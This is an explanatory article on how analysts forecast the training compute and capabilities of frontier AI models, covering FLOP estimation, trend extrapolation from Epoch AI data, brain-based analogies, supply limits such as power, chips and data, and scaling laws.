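# Forecasting frontier AI training compute and capability: trend extrapolation and analogy compared

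## What is being forecast, and what are the two methods?

Forecasters of frontier AI try to predict how much computation developers will use to train the largest models in some future year, and what those models will be able to do. Companies rely on such predictions when they order data centres and power supplies years before the models that will need them exist, and governments rely on them when they write rules. Forecasters use two main methods. Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it to later dates. Forecasting by analogy means predicting one case from one or more others that the forecaster judges similar, such as the human brain or an earlier technology. Many well-known forecasts combine the two methods.

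A frontier model is a model at or near the highest training compute or capability of its time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public data on AI models, uses a narrower definition in its charts, counting a model as frontier if it ranked in the top ten by training compute on release. The compute needed to qualify therefore rises every year.

### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. People often confuse this total with chip speed, which chip makers quote in FLOP per second.

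There are two ways to estimate it. The first counts the arithmetic. A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training the developer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens (a word or part of a word), and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. On the way forward, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. Then comes the backward pass, the calculation of how to change each parameter, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. Two plus four gives six:

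training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The second way starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their advertised peak speed that chips reach in practice. It falls well short of 100% because chips do no arithmetic while waiting for data from memory or other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its model database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

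Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in July 2024, makes a good test because Meta published nearly everything needed for both sums. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. So:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the figure Meta itself gives. For the hardware sum, Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces a table in which Meta put the training time at 30.84 million chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA lists the chip's peak speed as 989 trillion FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format concerned. Meta measured its utilisation at 38–43%. Taking 40%:

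30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second answer is about 16% higher than the first. Some of the gap probably comes from attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. The compute it needs grows with the length of the text, which the factor of six leaves out. The chip-hours may also include later stages of training. The gap hardly matters for forecasting. Even an outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed the usual 30–50% utilisation would have estimated between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10²⁵.

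Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a small part of the network. For these models, the first formula should use the number of active parameters, not the total. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, includes the example of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the full 400 billion would overestimate this by a factor of 31 and suggest that the model took more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, when it took about a thirtieth as much.

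Developers often do not publish these details, which makes the estimates rougher. Epoch AI grades each estimate by whether it is 90% confident that the true value lies within a factor of 3, 10, or 31. GPT-4 is in the last group because its estimate relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

For some models whose developers disclose little, Epoch estimates training compute from test scores, based on how much compute would normally produce such scores. This is reasonable as a last resort, but plotting capability against compute with these estimates is partly circular, because the compute figures were themselves derived from test scores. Epoch warns its users to leave these entries out of that kind of analysis.

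### Why the charts are logarithmic

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. The smallest model on the same list, a tiny version of Google's LaMDA, used 3.3 × 10¹⁸. On a bar chart where Llama 3.1 405B is one metre tall, GPT-3 would be about 8 millimetres tall and the small LaMDA less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre. All but the last few models would sit near the bottom of the chart. Longer periods are even harder to show this way, since Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* found that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010.

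A logarithmic axis fixes this by giving every factor of ten, or order of magnitude, the same height. It also turns steady percentage growth into a straight line. If compute starts at C₀ and multiplies by g every year, then after t years

C = C₀ × gᵗ, and so log₁₀ C = log₁₀ C₀ + t × log₁₀ g

The second equation is a straight line whose slope, log₁₀ g, is the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year. Forecasters also express this rate as a growth factor (g itself) or as a doubling time in months (12 × log 2 / log g). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of current growth rates, lists each trend in all three units. The last column here is calculated from the first.

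| What is growing | Growth factor a year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude a year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.7 | 17 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 | 30 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 5.8 years |

The choice of unit affects how large a disagreement looks. In an early analysis, OpenAI estimated that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, while Epoch AI, with about ten times as much data, estimated a doubling time closer to 6 months. The two estimates differ by only a couple of months, but they imply growth of roughly 11.5 and 4 times a year. If both trends ran for five years, they would end up about 200 times apart.

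The logarithmic scale is also why forecasters can use such rough data. At 5x a year, an estimate that is off by a factor of 3 shifts a point by about eight months along the trend, and one that is off by a factor of 31 shifts it by a little over two years. Random errors of this size mostly cancel out when there are many models on the chart, but errors in the same direction do not. If analysts consistently overestimated the newest and least documented models, the trend line would be too steep, and the error would grow with every year of extrapolation.

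### Compute is an input, capability is an output

Developers buy training compute in the hope of gaining capability, which has no natural unit. Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, or with summary measures. One such measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into a single number. Another, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate.

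A model's capability ranking can change quickly while its training compute stays fixed. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ranked third of 67 models on Epoch AI's ECI at its release and later 162nd of 240. Other developers had trained newer models, some with more compute and some with better methods, and we can't separate these two causes from the ranking alone. The distinction between compute and capability also matters for law, because compute is a good proxy for capability only if the two are closely linked. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the European Union's AI Act, examines this proxy for general-purpose models.

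Within a single family of models, training compute can predict benchmark scores closely. Before training its largest model, Meta's Llama Team forecast its score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. They trained small models with up to 10²² FLOP and fitted a line relating compute to the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. A second curve, which also used data from the older Llama 2 models, related that probability to the share of questions answered correctly. They then extrapolated to a run with 3,800 times the compute of their largest test model, and the forecast was only slightly too low. But the small models and the large one shared an architecture and a training recipe. Epoch AI notes that compute predicts scores less well when models differ in design, data or training, as they usually do between companies or years.

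Much of what changes between years is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. It comes from many mundane gains and a few large ones. For Llama 3, for example, Meta changed how it splits text into tokens, which raised the average token length from 3.17 to 3.94 characters on a sample of English. The model could therefore process about 24% more English text for the same number of tokens, and so for about the same compute.

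Forecasters combine these gains with physical compute in a single measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms improve so that the same result takes half as much compute each year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP three years after the base year would then have an effective compute of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because matching its result with the old methods would have taken eight times as much compute. On a logarithmic scale, the two kinds of growth add. Physical compute growing 5x a year contributes 0.7 orders of magnitude and algorithms improving 2x a year contribute 0.3, so effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year.

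Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by a factor for algorithmic progress, is a convenient way to relate an input, compute, to an output, capability. Researchers can in principle calculate physical compute from chips and electricity, but they have to infer the algorithmic multiplier by comparing how well old and new methods perform. Its value therefore depends on the performance test they choose, which makes a forecast of effective compute partly a forecast of capability, even when it is expressed in FLOP.

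### Extrapolation and analogy

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sort forecasts by source: expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-centric models (which project trends in processing power, hardware investment and training compute) and scenario analysis. The division into extrapolation and analogy doesn't follow these categories. An expert answering a survey, for example, might extend a trend or think about how long electricity took to reach factories. A forecast is an extrapolation if its number comes from AI's own history, and an analogy if it comes from the history of something else.

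Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity from its own past values. The forecaster chooses a measure and a rule for which models count, fits a curve (usually a straight line on a logarithmic scale), and extends it. This assumes that whatever drove the growth will keep driving it at the same rate. The method is attractive because the forecaster does not necessarily need to know what the drivers are, but forecasts can go wrong for the same reason.

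In forecasting by analogy, the number comes from the past or the properties of something else. The bet is that the two things are alike in the respect that matters, and there is usually plenty of room to argue about which respect that is. Forecasters of AI draw on three quite different kinds of analogy:

- **The brain.** The human brain is the one known system with human-level abilities, so its computation might indicate how much a machine would need. A biological anchor is an estimate of this sort, taken from the brain, a human lifetime or evolution.
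- **A statistical class of past cases.** A forecaster collects, say, ambitious technologies that researchers tried to build, and counts what share of them arrived within a given number of years. Such a group is a reference class, and the share is the starting probability for the new case.
- **A single earlier technology.** Here the forecaster looks at one history in detail, for instance the electrification of factories, and argues that AI will follow a similar course.

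These analogies fail in different ways. A biological anchor gives an estimate of compute, which can be wrong by many orders of magnitude if machines learn much more or less efficiently than brains do. A reference class gives a probability that changes with the choice of cases. A comparison with a single technology can be rich in detail, but it relies on only one case.

With either method, a forecaster must first define the target. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The survey's median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. Many readers would take these two targets for the same thing, but their median dates are 69 years apart.

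### One forecast that uses both

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict when an AI system will be able to do the work of a research scientist. A chart of training compute doesn't show how much compute such a system would need, so she estimates it by analogy with the human brain and concludes that training would take 10²⁹ FLOP (a number invented for this example).

She extrapolates the rest from Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2024. The target is about 2,600 times higher, or 3.4 orders of magnitude. At 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, compute reaches it after 4.9 years, in mid-2029. If she also counts algorithmic progress, at a made-up rate of 2x a year, effective compute gets there in about 3.4 years, at the end of 2027. If physical compute grows only 3x a year and algorithms don't improve, the date moves to late 2031.

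With the original 5x trend but a different reading of the brain, the target might be 10³² FLOP, which would move the date to late 2033. Each additional order of magnitude in the target delays the date by another 17 months. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report has the same basic structure but uses probability distributions instead of single numbers. Years of further data on training runs could show whether the growth rate is nearer 3x or 5x, but not whether the target should be 10²⁹ or 10³² FLOP.

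## How is the growth of training compute extrapolated, and what could stop it?

Analysts estimate how fast training compute is growing by fitting regressions to records of training runs. Their estimates range from 2.3x to 11.5x a year. Most of the disagreement comes from which models they count and which years they cover.

### Fitting the line

A forecaster starts with a list of models, their release dates and their estimated training compute, and must then decide which models to count. Most AI models are small, so a trend line fitted to all of them would describe ordinary research more than the largest training runs. Epoch AI fits one line to frontier models (those in the top ten by training compute when released) and another to a broader group of "notable" models. A model counts as notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, a record result on a recognised benchmark, historical importance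 or many users.

She then regresses the logarithm of compute on the release date:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t + error

Here C is a model's training compute and t is its release date in years. Regression finds the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The slope b is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year.

Epoch AI resamples its data to get an interval around the slope. It draws models at random from its list, allowing repeats, until it has a new list of the same length. It fits the line to the new list, repeats the process hundreds of times, and reports the range containing the middle 90% of the slopes. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates growth of 5x a year, with an interval of 4x to 6x.

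That interval shows how much the slope would change if chance had produced a slightly different set of models. It leaves out uncertainty about which group of models to use, when to start the trend and whether a straight line is the right fit. Even so, it can be very wide over short periods: for notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch found growth of 4.4x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x.

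Besides a straight line, Epoch tried a line with a bend, a line with a sudden jump, and a hyperbola, on which growth keeps accelerating. For notable models, none of these reliably fitted better than the straight line. For frontier models, a bend or a jump around 2018 fitted better in every resampled list, and growth was slower afterwards. The hyperbola fitted worse than the straight line.

### From 3.4 months to 5x a year

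OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 300,000 since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop soon, but also warned that past trends could not show how long it would last.

The analysis used only 15 systems. Near the end of its trend line was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and used far more compute than nearly every earlier system. If the doubling had continued, the largest training run would have grown more than 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, but GPT-3 used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The researcher Alex Lyzhov made this comparison in 2021 and concluded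 that growth had stalled.

Epoch AI's 2022 paper on three eras of machine learning, led by Jaime Sevilla, offered a way to reconcile the two findings. Sevilla and his colleagues examined 123 systems and separated a small group of unusually large models, starting with the first AlphaGo in 2015, from the rest. Training compute doubled about every 10 months for the large models and about every 6 months for the others. On this account, OpenAI had fitted a single trend to both groups, which made growth look faster than it was in either. They acknowledged that they had sorted the models by intuition and found a statistical rule for it afterwards, and the large group contained only 16 models.

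In 2024 Epoch switched to the top-ten rule, which produced a much higher estimate of growth at the frontier. The table shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on the sample. Where a source gives a doubling time, the growth factor is calculated from it.

| Analysis | Models | Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5x |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | Large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3x |
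| Epoch AI, 2022 | Other milestone models | 2010–2022 | 4.3x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten, without the two largest AlphaGo systems | 2018–2024 | 4.2x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten, with them | 2018–2024 | 3.3x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | All notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Top ten language models | mid-2020 to 2024 | 5.0x |
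| Epoch AI, 2026 | Top five language models | since 2020 | 5x |

Including two AlphaGo systems lowers the estimated recent growth rate of frontier training compute from 4.2x to 3.3x. Epoch prefers to exclude them because most of their compute went into generating training data through simulated games. That argument is reasonable, but a forecaster who made it only after seeing how it affected the growth rate would deserve some suspicion.

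The 9.5x growth in training compute for language models has a different explanation. In 2017 these models were small compared with the largest AI systems, so their developers could scale up quickly by catching up. Around 2020 they reached the frontier, and growth fell to about 5x. Extrapolating the 9.5x rate to 2030 would assume that catch-up growth could continue after language models had reached the frontier.

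The 5x annual growth for top language models since 2020 is the best of these rates for predicting the largest run of 2030, because developers now spend the most on these models. Epoch earlier recommended 4–5x a year and tested this range by extrapolating from GPT-3 to predict the training compute of later models. Growth of 4x a year predicts 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of December 2023, and 5x predicts 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, took 5 × 10²⁵.

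This test favors the extrapolation, since Gemini Ultra was among the models used to find the growth rate. Epoch also asked what a forecaster could have known in June 2020, when the available data gave growth rates of 3.2x per year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Over three and a half years, those rates give a range of about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The range contains the right answer, but its top is about 15 times its bottom.

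### What the growth consists of

Growth in training compute can come from more chips, faster chips, higher utilisation or longer runs. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI measured all of these factors except utilisation, which seemed to be rising by about 1.1x a year in the few models with data.

| Factor | Growth a year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 40% |
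| Length of the run | 1.53x | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, but Epoch's direct estimate for the same period is 4.2x. The two figures differ because some developers disclose how many chips they used and others how long they trained, so each rate comes from a somewhat different set of models. If every factor were known for every model, the slopes of their logarithms would add up exactly to the slope for compute. To check this, Epoch kept only the models with all three figures, multiplied the figures for each model, and then fitted the line. The result was 4.3x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate.

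The mismatch is larger when the rates come from different studies. According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch found that the number of chips in AI supercomputers had grown 1.6x a year since 2019, and chip performance by another 1.6x. Run length for top language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. Multiplying the three rates gives about 3.6x a year, well short of the 5x growth in training compute for those models. But the supercomputer figures describe the machines companies built, and developers can also increase training compute by using more of a machine for a single run.

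The growth can also be split into growth in spending and growth in compute per dollar. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had risen 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5x a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49x annual improvement in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2x, close to the measured 5x. Some of this agreement is luck, since the 1.49x covers only the years since 2023. On these newer figures, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) also attributes most of the growth in compute since 2010 to higher spending.

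Chips get better every year, but most of the growth in training compute has happened because companies decided to buy more of them and run them for longer. The trend therefore looks less like a law of technology than Moore's law does.

### From Grok 4 to 2030

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's summary of its research names it as the largest known training run. Projecting from it to July 2030 takes one line:

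compute in July 2030 = 5 × 10²⁶ × g⁵

| Growth a year | Largest run in July 2030 | When a run reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | Late 2030 |
| 4x | 5 × 10²⁹ | Late 2029 |
| 5x | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | Spring 2029 |

Compute growing 5x a year ends up 13 times larger after five years than compute growing 3x a year. However, the dates in the last column, which may matter more to someone planning a power station, differ by less than two years.

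Projecting from a single model, Grok 4, adds some error. Record training compute grew by about 4.2x a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, which left Grok 4 at less than half of what steady 5x growth would have produced. The table's 5x projection is about a factor of two too low if Grok 4 merely fell below a trend that still holds, but too high if growth was already slowing.

The 2 × 10²⁹ in the last column comes from *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024), a feasibility study for Epoch. It concluded that developers could probably train a model with that much compute by 2030 if they were willing to pay for it. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so the record would have to grow about 3.3x a year to reach it by July 2030.

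Sevilla and colleagues extrapolated the supply of each input to training, such as chips and electricity, using the plans of chipmakers and utilities. They then worked out the largest training run that each supply would allow. A regression on past models, by contrast, assumes that developers will get the inputs they need.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus (1–5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
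| Power across many sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI also draws a brief analogy in the study, pointing out that 4x annual growth in compute is faster than the peak growth of mobile phones (2x), solar power (1.5x) or genome sequencing (3.3x). A forecast based on those technologies would have predicted slower growth in AI compute than had already occurred. The study bases its estimate on supply rather than on this analogy.

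### Power, chips and data

Epoch expected power to run short first. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch assumed that by 2030 chips would do four times as much work per unit of energy, that a simpler number format would double that efficiency, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving roughly 200 times Llama's demand, or about 6 gigawatts.

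That is more than the 1–5 gigawatts Epoch thought possible at a single campus, so a developer might have to spread the run over several sites. Epoch judged this technically feasible because the sites only need to exchange updates after each batch of training data. Delays in that exchange would matter only for much larger runs, as the last row of the table shows. The power needed for the 5x projection, however, is close to the most Epoch thought one developer could gather across the whole United States.

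The chip forecast has held up well so far. Epoch estimated that a 2 × 10²⁹ run would need about 20 million chips equivalent to NVIDIA's H100. If a single laboratory could get a fifth of the supply, the world would need about 100 million. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins this memory to the processor. In *Compute Forecast*, which supports the scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) considered the same bottlenecks and projected a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If the 2027 projection is also about right, the world will have enough chips for a 2 × 10²⁹ run well before 2030, though no single company may have enough of them.

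Data is the hardest limit to estimate. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of text, about 30 times as much. Developers usually scale up a model and its data together, so 30 times the data would mean 30 times the parameters and 900 times the compute, up to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows 4x or 5x a year from Grok 4, a developer would reach that point between late 2028 and early 2029. Going further would require images, video, repeated text or data generated by other models. Nobody knows how useful those sources would be for training, so the range in the table spans more than three orders of magnitude.

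### Money and lead times

Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 1.49x a year, a dollar will buy about seven times as much compute in 2030. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then cost around $27 billion, and the 5x projection's run of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than $200 billion. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars. Companies now spend far more, but a $200 billion run would need a business case that no earlier run has required.

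A company also can't turn money into compute immediately. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Electrical transformers can take up to two years to arrive. In the 2024 study, new American power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines took about ten years to complete. A developer that wants to train a model using 6 gigawatts of power in 2030 may therefore have to rely on grid projects that started around 2020 or build its own power plant next to the data centre.

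These delays make the next two years partly predictable, because the chips for a training run in 2028 will mostly go into buildings that already exist or are under construction. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by July 2030 would require the same rate, although this trend covers only a short period.

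Meta's planned Hyperion site allows a more concrete check of the projections. Epoch expects it to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Training a model on the whole site for nine months, at 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, would provide about 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The model would be ready in late 2028, when the 4x projection is 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the 5x projection is more than 9 × 10²⁸. A single site could therefore come close to the 4x projection if Meta used it for nothing else. Switching to an 8-bit format could double the compute it provides.

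### The nine-month limit

A third of the growth since 2018 has come from longer training runs, but runs can't keep getting longer. A developer that starts a long run has to commit to its methods and, in a simple economic model, to its chips. A competitor that starts later can use better methods and chips, and may overtake it.

Suppose a run has to finish by a certain date, and that chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of G each year. Starting earlier gives the run more time but worse technology. A run that lasts L years achieves an amount of useful work proportional to

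L × G^(−L)

which is greatest when L = 1 / ln G. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35x, so G is 4.05. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's median estimate. If algorithms improved 6x a year, the best length would fall below six months. Faster algorithmic progress would, in this respect, slow the growth of physical compute.

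If the length of training runs keeps growing 1.4x a year, it will reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch's interval is August 2025 to September 2029. Compute growth would then fall from 5x a year to 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6x, if everything else stayed the same. Using 5x until July 2027 and 3.6x afterwards gives 5.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in July 2030, which is about a third of the straight 5x projection and close to the 4x one.

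Developers could make up for it by adding chips faster. They might also add new chips to a run after it has started, which would weaken the assumption that they must commit at the beginning. Even so, I would not take a constant 5x as the default, because anyone who does now has to show why another factor would speed up just as this one stops.

### The leading laboratories' share

The compute available for the largest run depends on how much the world has, what share of it one laboratory controls, and what share of that the laboratory uses for a single run. Only the world total can keep growing indefinitely, because neither share can exceed 100%.

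In May 2026, Epoch AI tentatively estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4x a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If two companies with a combined 20% share grew 4x a year while the world's stock kept tripling, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. Dean's forecast likewise combines growth in world compute, 2.25x a year, with growth in the leading company's share, 1.5x a year, so the company's compute grows 3.4x a year.

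Once the leaders can take little more computing power from others, their growth has to slow towards that of the whole industry. Epoch calculates that sustaining 4x growth a year would then require global spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The computing power of new chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year. If the largest training run grew 4x a year until July 2028 and 2.5x a year for the next two years, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the same figure as in the 2024 feasibility study.

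The share of its chips that a laboratory gives to one run is harder to predict. The feasibility study assumed that the leading company could devote about 80% of its available chips to training. Dean expected only about 20% to go to training runs in 2027, with much of the rest used for experiments and generating data. Epoch AI found that experiments already took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. The difference between 80% and 20% is a factor of four, equal to one year of growth at 4x per year.

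### GPT-5 and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI used to train each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times more compute than the one before. But it probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in where extra compute was most useful.

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to improve its behaviour and its ability to solve problems. Most used to spend about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, new post-training methods for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match a model that would otherwise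 have needed $200 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more time and experiments while competitors were catching up.

Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 of them at the start of 2025. Another hundredfold increase in training compute from GPT-4 would have required around half of them for three months.

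The compute figures are uncertain. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it inferred from benchmark scores using a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Elsewhere, Epoch expects that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would suggest several times more compute than the listed figure. The higher figure would make the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 larger.

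A regression on the top five models can miss a break like this. If a leading laboratory releases a model that uses too little compute to make the list, the sample excludes it and the trend appears unbroken. Epoch noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew 5x a year. The regression also leaves out research compute outside the final run, because the definition of training compute covers only that run. OpenAI's estimated spending on all research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

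Epoch expected the break to be temporary. Developers were scaling up post-training so quickly that it would soon use as much compute as pre-training, and further growth would then require larger total compute budgets. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You expected no pre-training run to reach 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027, whereas growth of 5x a year from Grok 4 would have reached that size by the end of 2025.

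OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but the public data aren't enough to tell whether the prediction was right. Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025. Its research summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run that September, when 5x growth would have put the record above 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Growth may have slowed, or larger runs may have happened that outsiders couldn't measure. The summary may also be out of date, since the site it lists as the largest data centre is smaller than the one listed on Epoch's dashboard.

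OpenAI also paused some training for safety reasons in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its post-training, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

If training compute grows 5x a year, a two-week pause lowers the compute expected on a given date by only about 6%, while a one-year pause lowers it by a factor of five. A developer would keep receiving chips during a pause, so it could make up much of the shortfall with a larger run afterwards. But the length of a pause depends on incidents, safeguards and the decisions of a few people, none of which are included in a regression of compute on release date.

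## How is capability extrapolated?

Even if forecasters knew future training compute exactly, they would still have to predict what the resulting models could do. They do this in two ways. Some start with compute and predict how well a model of a given size will fit its training text, then try to estimate from that fit how well the model will perform on real tasks. Others plot a measure of capability against release dates, without using compute.

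### From compute to loss, and from loss to tasks

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The average over many tokens shows how well the model predicts text, and lower is better. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and training tokens D:

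L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The loss can't fall below 1.69, because nobody can fully predict human writing. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters and text. For a model with the parameters and tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives a loss of 1.82. With ten times the compute (3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens), it gives 1.78, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 16.2% to 16.9%. These figures illustrate the size of the effect but aren't Llama's real results, because DeepMind fitted the constants to its own text.

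Loss has followed curves like this over many orders of magnitude, which makes it one of the most predictable results of a training run. But a small improvement in predicting text could raise performance on a difficult task a great deal or not at all, and the formula doesn't predict which.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tested how well loss predicts performance on difficult tasks. They compared 18 reasoning models from six families on six benchmarks, including olympiad programming and graduate-level science. Ranking the models by their loss on ordinary web text gave a correlation of only 0.36 with their order on the benchmarks (1 would be perfect agreement). The correlation can be much stronger within one family, as Meta's forecast of Llama's ARC Challenge score showed. Even then, small models may all fail a hard benchmark,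 so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate.

Their alternative was to measure how well each model predicted the steps in worked solutions. Combining such measurements raised the correlation to 0.81 and roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's later accuracy from early in its training, across an 18-fold increase in compute. The method requires a partly trained model, so a developer can use it during training, but it can't be used now to forecast the models of 2030.

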